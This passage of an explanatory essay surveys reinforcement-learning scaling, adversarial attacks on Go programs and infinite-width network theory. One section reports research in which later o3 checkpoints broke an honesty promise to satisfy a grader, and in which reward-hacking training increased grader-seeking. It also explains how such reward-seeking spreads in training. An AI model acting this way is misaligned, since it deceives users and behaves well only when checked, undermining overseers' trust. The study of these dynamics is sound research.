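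Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a commentary in an AI research newsletter, therefore considers these curves much less fundamental than scaling laws for next-token prediction. It treats them mainly as a way to compare algorithms and get the most out of a given base model. It also notes that the study does not cover how different training data change the results or how to choose a base model.

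An average pass rate also doesn't show how a model's failures are spread across problems. A model that scores 61 per cent might solve 61 per cent of the problems every time and the rest never, or it might solve every problem 61 per cent of the time. In the first case, more training of the same kind may have nothing left to reinforce. In the second, the model already has the required abilities but uses them unreliably.

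### New abilities or sharper ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate reliability from ability by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. (For programming and images, the starting models had also had some supervised training.)

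Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. After training, it solves the easier problem 90 per cent of the time but never solves the harder one.

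| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better on average but reduced the range of problems it can solve. In GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, the base model would fail every attempt at the harder problem 72 per cent of the time, so that problem would usually contribute nothing to training.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods sharpen abilities the base model already has. The base models could plausibly have produced the trained models' solutions, judging by the probabilities they gave them. Six algorithms performed about equally well, and with all of them the trained model's success rate on one attempt remained far below the base model's success rate in 256 attempts. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model, however, did add abilities.

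Yue and colleagues argue against attributing the base models' correct answers to luck. Random typing would eventually produce a correct answer, but they note that the base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts. A model could also guess a number after faulty reasoning, but they point out that guesswork almost never gets a program through its tests. They also read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

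Other researchers have reported that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and found solution strategies that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training with a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the problems. That could help with the lack of signal from failed attempts, because a model that has mastered easier problems may begin to solve harder ones occasionally. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to current methods and suggest longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways past the limit.

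The difference between sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones is partly one of degree. If a base model finds a proof once in a billion attempts, it has the ability only in a technical sense, and training that raises the rate to one in two has in practice created it. But if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens, the base model largely sets the ceiling, and more reinforcement learning alone will bring models up to that ceiling rather than to 100 per cent.

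### FrontierMath and freelance work

Individual training recipes have hit ceilings, but the field as a whole has approached a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). This shows that a plateau in one recipe is poor evidence of a limit on what later systems can do. It doesn't settle the sharpening dispute, because developers changed base models, training methods and much else during those months.

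Scores on paid work are lower. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a best score of 41.3 per cent. This is also rapid progress, since the best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. The gap between the two benchmarks may exist partly because a program can check a mathematical answer but not a freelance project, though the projects also require a wider range of skills.

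A perfect score on FrontierMath would mean that every final answer was correct, even if some of the reasoning was not. A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would mean that the agent's work was never judged worse than the professional's. Work far better than the professional's earns no extra credit, so an agent could score 100 per cent even if its work was far from the best possible.

Neither score measures regret over the range of goals that theorems about agents cover. Richens and colleagues' theorem, for example, requires a bounded failure rate on every goal up to a certain depth in one environment. An agent could answer every mathematics question correctly and still fail badly at such goals. Tan and colleagues' models improved on new mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to competition questions, but they gained only marginally in programming and science, and the larger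 models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Models that aim at the grader

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever its grader rewards. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that tries to do the task behaves identically to one that tries to please the grader, so this behaviour doesn't reveal which aim the model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which such beliefs affect the model's behaviour.

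One method trains two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implies that the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. Both copies then do the same task, and the difference in their behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

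Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking its promise. The table gives the share of cases in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
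|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made the early version of the model more honest than it had been. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had an effect of its own. But they found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little.

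This is evidence against a strong reading of Turner's argument that reward merely reinforces habits. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, which a fixed habit would not explain. The result is compatible with his weaker claim that a model trained on reward need not aim at reward, since Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the situation. Their method also cannot show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

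Meinke (2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. OpenAI's boat hacked its reward by driving in circles for points, without any concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by not cheating on a programming test because a grader would probably notice. It then behaves as intended only as long as it expects someone to check. The two tendencies may still reinforce each other. Højmark and colleagues found that training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards increased its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

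*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the increase when it applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The amount or variety of training might explain the difference, but a single replication cannot show this.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models how training spreads a trait. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which the average level of a trait changes according to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose half of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the others. If each round of training reproduced attempts in proportion to their success,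 the share with such reasoning would rise from 50 to 60 per cent after one round and to 69 per cent after two. The trait spreads as long as it tends to occur in successful attempts, even if it doesn't cause the success. In a small simulation with GRPO, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures each training pressure that makes a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several reinforcement-learning setups.

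*Physics of RL*, which studies a toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 steps, spread evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100 steps of reinforcement, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can get reinforcement in all 10,000. If training is varied enough, reward-seeking can come to dominate in the toy model even if it is very rare at the start.

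Trying to do what the user wants also works in many environments, as long as graders reward it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as only one of a family of motivations that would earn the highest possible reward in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A model with a 100 per cent pass rate could have any of these motivations, because they would all produce the same score.

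## How far superhuman game programs are from perfect play

Games allow a stricter comparison than mathematics tests because researchers can calculate the best play in some games, either in every position or against every opponent. By this standard, programs that easily beat the best humans are almost perfect in some games and very far from perfect in others.

### Perfect play, solved games and exploitability

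In chess, Go or Connect Four, both players see the whole board. Each position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move if neither player makes a mistake from then on. Perfect play means never choosing a move that makes this outcome worse.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three senses of "solved". A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know who should win from the starting position. It is weakly solved if we also have a practical strategy that secures this result against any opponent, and strongly solved if we have such a strategy for every legal position. Researchers have solved Connect Four, checkers, and chess positions with up to seven pieces, but not full chess or Go. Endgame tables list the outcome and the best moves for each of the solved chess positions.

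When players have hidden cards or move at the same time, the best strategy usually involves choosing some moves at random. Researchers generally measure the quality of a strategy in these games by its exploitability, which is how much more a perfect opponent could win against it, on average, than against perfect play.

In rock paper scissors, the perfect strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, and no opponent can do better than break even against it. Suppose a player instead chooses rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of the rounds and loses 30 per cent, a net gain of 0.1 wins per round. No other reply does better, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.1. Yet the biased player comes out ahead against people who always choose scissors, while the perfect player only breaks even, so a tournament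 full of such people would rank the biased player higher.

### Poker

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes and about 320 trillion decision points. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had "essentially" solved it. Their algorithm plays against itself repeatedly, tracks how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifts towards the actions it should have taken. The average of its strategies approaches perfect play.

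To decide how close was close enough, they imagined somebody playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The unit of stakes is the big blind, a compulsory bet. Luck typically moves the result of one hand by about 5 big blinds, so over a lifetime it moves the average result by

5/√61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds per hand.

If a strategy for heads-up limit Texas hold'em has an exploitability below about 0.001 big blinds per hand, it has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing ahead of the opponent that best exploits it, even after a human lifetime of play. The computed solution to the game met this standard. It is an enormous table of probabilities, not a neural network, and took more than 900 years of processor time to compute.

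In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of chips, which makes the game far too large for such a table. The leading programs of 2016 therefore solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested four strong programs, including the second and third in that year's main computer competition. Each program faced an opponent that was given its strategy and used its bets to estimate the probability of each hidden hand. This opponent looked only one action ahead, so a perfect one might have won more.

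Every program lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. In matches between the top three programs, the winning margin was always less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, more than a hundred times smaller than the exploitability of the two of them that Lisý and Bowling tested. The third-placed program had lost to the second in direct play but was the less exploitable of the two.

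### Chess and Go endgames

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared it with endgame tables in about 20.6 million four-piece positions. A mistake was any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Adding up their results for six kinds of endgame gives these error rates:

| Network | Without search | With 400 steps of search per move |
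|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With three pieces, the strong network made no mistakes when it searched. This is good evidence that training and search can bring a network very close to perfect play, at least when few pieces remain.

Endgames with more pieces are harder to play perfectly. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested a later version of Leela without search. It erred in about 0.9 per cent of four-piece positions and 1.7 per cent of five-piece positions. Even very deep searches can fail on composed problems. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela missed after examining 60 million positions, 92.5 per cent of which followed a single wrong first move.

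Similar tests exist for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. An exact solver can handle Go endgames in which secure stones divide the board into separate small contests. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, had KataGo play this solver from winning positions, and KataGo kept the win in 90.8 per cent of one set. On 22 harder puzzles from a book, it found a winning move 74 per cent of the time when it searched 100 positions. Its success rate rose with more search at first, then began to fall. In one puzzle, KataGo never settled on the only winning move, however long it searched. These puzzles are often decided by half a point, so they exaggerate how much such errors would matter in ordinary games.

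### Hex and the cost of perfect play

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. The board can be any size, so Jones (*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, 2021) could vary the game's difficulty as well as the amount of training. Jones trained about 200 networks by self-play on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The 9 by 9 board is the largest on which an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly.

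Strength rose smoothly with compute until it levelled off at perfect play. Before that point, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. The best networks were competitive with MoHex at every board size, and reaching that level on the 9-by-9 board took less than three hours of training on one graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

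In Hex, adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If this continued up to 19 by 19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million (7¹⁰) times as much compute as on the 9-by-9 board, or nearly 100,000 years on the same card.

An even match with a perfect player is also weaker evidence than it seems. The first player can always win at Hex, so MoHex begins half its games in a lost position, where every move counts as perfect, even one that causes its opponent little trouble. A network could therefore match MoHex and still lose to someone who looked for its weaknesses.

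### Nim and Chomp

Self-play can also fail in games with a simple optimal strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary shows who is winning. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against perfect play. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, with two ones in each column, so the player to move will lose.

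*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) reports how well networks in AlphaZero-style programs trained on Nim could tell won positions from lost ones. Accuracy reached 90 per cent with five heaps, but was only a little over 60 per cent with six and close to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, with seven. Hiding a few counters in Nim can remove every clue to who is winning, whereas seeing most of the board in Go or chess gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Self-play makes this worse because the programs play badly early in training, so those games often label won positions as lost.

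These networks were small and searched at most 100 steps per move, so larger ones might handle seven heaps. But a few lines of code can apply the rule for evaluating a position, even with hundreds of heaps, so the difficulty is in learning the rule.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who gets the best result from the starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in any position. For example, a game of Nim might start with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. If the first player removes the heap of two, an even number of single counters remains and that player is certain to win. A program could memorise this opening and always win when it moves first, without being able to judge most other positions.

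Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested AlphaZero-style programs on Chomp. Each move in Chomp removes a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the top-left corner square loses. On a 10-by-11 board, an ordinary AlphaZero-style program played none of 60 games against itself perfectly. When the researchers added a solver's moves to its training, it played all 60 perfectly, but from random positions on the same board it chose a winning move only 29 times out of 35.

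In Connect Four, neither version played a perfect game in 60 attempts. The solver's help raised the share of best moves only from 79 to 85 per cent. The solver ranks quicker wins higher, so some of the moves that fell short of best only delayed a win, but the ordinary program also made moves that gave up a forced win.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability in the full game of Go, but any opponent that beats it gives a lower bound. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary network entirely on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network while planning its moves. Its training took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

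The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until just before the capture.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they are uncertain by more than ten percentage points, but the adversary clearly still won most of the time.

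Human amateurs beat the adversary, so it did not win by being good at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

### Defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in the middle of such an attack. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

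In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine rounds of training KataGo to resist it. The other was a Go program built from a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer suspected that convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings.

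All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. Each row of the table is for a different attacker:

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

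Five of the six attackers used variants of the ring. The first tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. Human players can easily handle all the variants, but KataGo's training on some of them did not carry over to the rest. Since the transformer shares the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program in self-play faces only opponents that misjudge the same positions it does.

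Their newest target dates from May 2024, so today's KataGo may be harder to beat.

### Which kind of strength the theorems need

KataGo had been in public use for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited this weakness. Its record until then showed that it beat the opponents it faced, but not that its play was close to optimal against every possible opponent.

A good playing record is the right kind of evidence that a program meets the condition of a theorem about average regret, such as Nayebi's. A worst-case condition, such as the one in Richens and colleagues' theorem, must also hold against opponents nobody has thought of. An adversary with a fixed policy is part of the environment, and since amateurs can beat it, the best policy presumably wins nearly every game against it. KataGo won 2.7 per cent of its games against such an adversary at 4,096 positions per move, a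 failure rate of about 97 per cent.

Conant and Ashby's theorem requires the best response in every state that can occur, which is closer to a strong solution of a game than to a weak one. Low exploitability is not enough to meet this condition. The improved Chomp program played perfectly from the starting position but would not meet it.

### Whether search, scale or more training would close the holes

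Unlimited search would make any of these programs perfect, but the benefit of feasible amounts has varied. Against the original adversary, searching about 2,400 times as many positions cut KataGo's losses only from 97 to 72 per cent of games. Search helped the version of KataGo with nine rounds of defence much more. One attacker's win rate against that version fell from 81 per cent at 512 positions per move to 4 per cent at 4,096, although a different attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536.

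The main evidence for scale comes from chess endgames and Hex on small boards, where training drove errors close to zero. These games are small enough that training can cover most kinds of position many times. In Go, Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against the strongest KataGo network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against an even earlier one. The weakness it exploited therefore did not shrink steadily as KataGo improved, and later networks may have acquired it.

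More adversarial training is the most promising of the three. Defending against any one attack takes little compute, but finding new attacks takes much more. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Methods that find weaknesses with less compute would let developers train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for situations that a program handles badly. In limit hold'em, an algorithm designed to reduce exploitability nearly eliminated it, although that success depended on storing an action for every decision in the game.

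Wang and colleagues think that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take an impractical amount of compute. KataGo would then be close to optimal against every opponent that anyone could feasibly train, which is a bounded version of the worst-case condition. Researchers could test whether ordinary scaling also has this effect by training attackers against a series of increasingly strong programs and measuring whether the compute needed for a successful attack grows faster or slower than the compute used to train the program.

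## Theories of the limit that misdescribed real networks

Scientists often study a system in an extreme case where the mathematics is simple. Physicists, for example, derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and apply it to real gases. Deep-learning theorists do the same with neural networks, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) treats solvable limits as a pillar of the field. Experiments have tested several of these limits, and some describe networks very unlike the ones people use.

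### Infinite width and the fixed kernel

The width of a hidden layer is the number of neurons in it. The values these neurons take for a given input are the network's features, its internal description of the input. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) let the width of every hidden layer go to infinity while keeping the depth and the training data fixed.

When training corrects a network's output on one input, its outputs on other inputs change too. For a small correction at x, the change at x′ is proportional to

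K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θ × ∂f(x′)/∂θ,

where f is the output and the sum runs over all the parameters θ. This quantity is the neural tangent kernel, and a large value means that the network treats the two inputs as similar. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width it stays constant, so the architecture and the distribution of the random starting parameters determine it before training begins.

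This result solved an open problem by showing what a deep network converges to during training. With squared error, the output follows a linear equation and ends at a perfect fit to the training data, provided the kernel meets a mild condition. But the proof implies that each neuron's response changes less during training as the network gets wider. The output can still change a great deal because many tiny changes add up, but the network learns no new features.

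Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called the lack of feature learning in this limit a fatal weakness of the theory as a model of practical networks. They proved that pretraining in this limit gives a network no advantage over random parameters when it is transferred to another task with a new output layer, although such transfer is one of the main uses of pretraining. They also computed the limit for a program that learns to represent words as lists of numbers. Its representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while networks that could learn features separated the cities from the states.

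### Lazy training and finite networks

Six months after the kernel result, *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) argued that the kernel behavior was caused by the scale of the model's output rather than the network's width. Suppose a model's output starts at zero and we multiply it by a large number α. The parameters then need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in output. Over such a short distance, almost any smooth model behaves like its linear approximation, whatever its width. Chizat and colleagues called this lazy training.

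On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary training gave two well-known network designs, VGG-11 and ResNet, accuracies of 89.7 and 91.0 per cent. Lazy versions of the same designs scored 61.7 and 56.7 per cent, worse than some older methods that learn no features. This comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of the kernel limit, because the lazy networks also got only 61 and 55 per cent of their training photographs right and so had not reached the perfect fit that the theory describes.

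Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by computing the infinite network's predictions directly. They compared three designs on CIFAR-10, at first training the finite networks with small steps and no weight decay, as the theory assumes:

| Design | One finite network | Average of 64 finite networks | Infinite network |
|---|---|---|---|
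| Fully connected | 48% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 57% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80% | 84% | 77% |

For the two weaker designs, the limit performed better than a single finite network and about as well as an average of many. It fell short for the strongest design, which averages its features over the whole image. Large steps and weight decay, both common in practice, also made finite networks stop matching infinite ones. With weight decay and early stopping, a finite network of the second design reached 76 per cent.

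*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) reports realistic settings in which real networks improve with data at a significantly better exponent than their kernels do. If the network's error falls as D^(−0.5) and the kernel's as D^(−0.3), for instance, where D is the size of the training set, 100 times as much data cuts the network's error tenfold and the kernel's only about fourfold. The theory then describes the network less well as the training set grows. The paper also reports that a real network's kernel keeps changing through most of training.

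The kernel limit still has uses. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which changes it comparatively little, is close to linear.

### Guarantees against overfitting

Another body of theory concerned networks with far more parameters than training examples. Its standard tool, uniform convergence, bounds the gap between training error and error on fresh data for every function in a class at once. If a network can represent M functions and trains on m examples, then with 95 per cent probability none of those functions has a gap larger than

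√(ln(20M)/(2m)).

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^32,000,000 functions. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives a maximum gap of about 15, which is useless because error rates cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about a billion examples, and adding parameters loosens it further.

Such a bound fails to rule out overfitting, but it does not predict it. Many researchers nonetheless expected networks with too many parameters to overfit, and hoped that some hidden simplicity explained why they often did not. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues undermined this explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. With unchanged settings, the networks fitted these labels perfectly, although their error on new photographs was 90 per cent, the same as guessing.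 As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a simple class of functions could not have fitted random labels. So the networks could represent functions that generalise badly, but training on the true labels still found ones that generalise well.

One response is to apply the bound only to functions that training finds. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases where this also fails. All the functions in the restricted class have a true error below some small ε, but the tightest possible uniform bound still allows a gap of more than 1 − ε between training error and true error. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that these cases do not rule out useful uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

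The older, textbook expectation was right about the first part of the double-descent curve, where error on fresh data falls and then rises as a model gains parameters. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes a peak at the size where the model can only just fit its training data, followed by a second fall. At the peak, the model has very few ways to fit the noise in its data. A larger model can fit its data perfectly in many ways, and training tends to find a relatively simple one. Adding data can therefore increase the error. For a linear model with 1,000 parameters, going from 500 to 1,000 noisy examples moves the model onto the peak.

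*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that physicists had described this curve about three decades earlier and that it also occurs in linear models. It argues that larger models past the peak can be more compressible, and that bounds based on compressibility can track the second fall. On this account, counting parameters was the wrong way to measure a model's complexity.

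But double descent is also a poor guide to language models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how these models scale, perhaps because early stopping and the usual training algorithm remove the peak.

### Steps beyond the stability threshold

Training moves the parameters downhill on the loss in steps. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter x as ½ax², where a is the curvature. A step of size η multiplies x by

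1 − ηa.

When gradient descent is run on the loss ax²/2 with a = 20, a step size of 0.09 multiplies x by −0.8 at each step, so x shrinks towards the minimum at zero. A step size of 0.11 multiplies x by −1.2, so after 20 steps x is 38 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start. The threshold for the step size η is 2/a, which is 0.1 here. For a network, the classical rule is that the sharpness, which is the loss's largest curvature in any direction, must stay below 2/η. As the step size shrinks to zero, training follows a smooth path called gradient flow, which many theorists study because it is easier to analyse.

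*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the sharpness of networks during full-batch training, which uses the whole training set for every step. The sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it. The loss began to jump up and down, as the rule suggests, but it kept falling over longer periods instead of diverging.

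When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network by gradient flow, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Keeping sharpness below the threshold of 2 divided by the step size would therefore require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps. The threshold at that step size is 12.5, so the faster run should also have ended in a much flatter region of the loss than gradient flow reached.

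Many of the networks tested closely followed gradient flow, the limit of tiny steps, until the sharpness reached 2/η, and left it soon afterwards. Gradient flow therefore described these networks well up to a threshold that can be calculated from the step size η. The problem would not have shown up in the kernel limit, because the curvature of an infinitely wide network in that limit does not rise during training.

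The precise result holds only for full-batch training. Developers normally compute each step from a small random batch. The sharpness then need not settle at a fixed value, although larger steps still lead to flatter regions. Simon and colleagues describe later work that explains the full-batch case. In that work, the oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, and gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature predicts the path of training well for several algorithms.

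### A second infinite-width limit

A short calculation shows why features freeze in the kernel limit, and how to stop it. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = s × Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx),

where φ is a fixed curve, the parameters uᵢ and vᵢ start as random numbers of about size 1, and s is a scale factor. The features are the values φ(uᵢx). Ignoring constants, a training step of size r has two effects:

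- The gradient for each uᵢ contains the factor s, so each feature changes by about rs.
- The n changes all push the output in the same direction, so the output changes by about s × n × rs, or rns².

Useful and stable training requires the output to change by about 1 at any width, so r must be 1/(ns²). Each feature then changes by about

rs = 1/(ns).

Jacot and colleagues' limit corresponds to s = 1/√n, which gives a feature change of 1/√n. This change is 0.001 with a million neurons and zero at infinite width, where the network fits its data without learning features. If s = 1/n instead, the features change by about 1 at every width, so an infinitely wide network still learns features as it fits its data.

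The choice of 1/√n looked natural because it makes the network's initial outputs about 1 in size. With s = 1/n, the random terms nearly cancel, and the initial output shrinks to zero as the width grows. Yang and Hu show that this shrinkage is unavoidable if the network is to learn features in the limit. For a broad family of scalings and networks of any depth, they prove that if training is stable and changes the output in the limit, the network either learns features or has a fixed kernel, but never both. The default settings of common software lead to a fixed kernel at infinite width. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrisation, or µP, which lets every layer change as much as possible without instability.

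In their word-representation experiment, the infinite µP network did better than finite ones, and finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced a practical use for µP. Under standard scaling, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small model is too high for a large one. Under µP, the best rate stays nearly constant, so a developer can tune a small model and use the same settings for one that would be far too expensive to tune directly.

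Finite networks do not match even this limit perfectly. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) found that on an easy image task, networks of different realistic widths made the same predictions throughout training. On harder image tasks and language modelling, their predictions diverged as training went on. Part of the difference was random variation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/width and can be removed by averaging several networks. The rest was a systematic disadvantage of narrow networks, which remained after averaging. Simon and colleagues add that the theory does not fully explain why transfer works so well, since the width of practical networks is much smaller than the size of their training sets.

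*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) describes another scaling for width, in which networks with more than four layers start at a point where the gradient is zero. Depth also has at least two limits, depending on whether each layer's contribution shrinks as 1/depth or 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues report that transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in the two limits, and that nobody yet knows which matters more.

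Many theorists nevertheless believe that practical networks are noisy approximations to some infinite network, and that larger ones come closer to it, as a weather model with a finer grid comes closer to the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say it is neither precise nor proven. It would be false if finite size had a general benefit that developers could not get any other way. Even if it is true, the infinite network need not be the ideal predictor, because width alone does not remove the limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass.

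### When a limit describes practice

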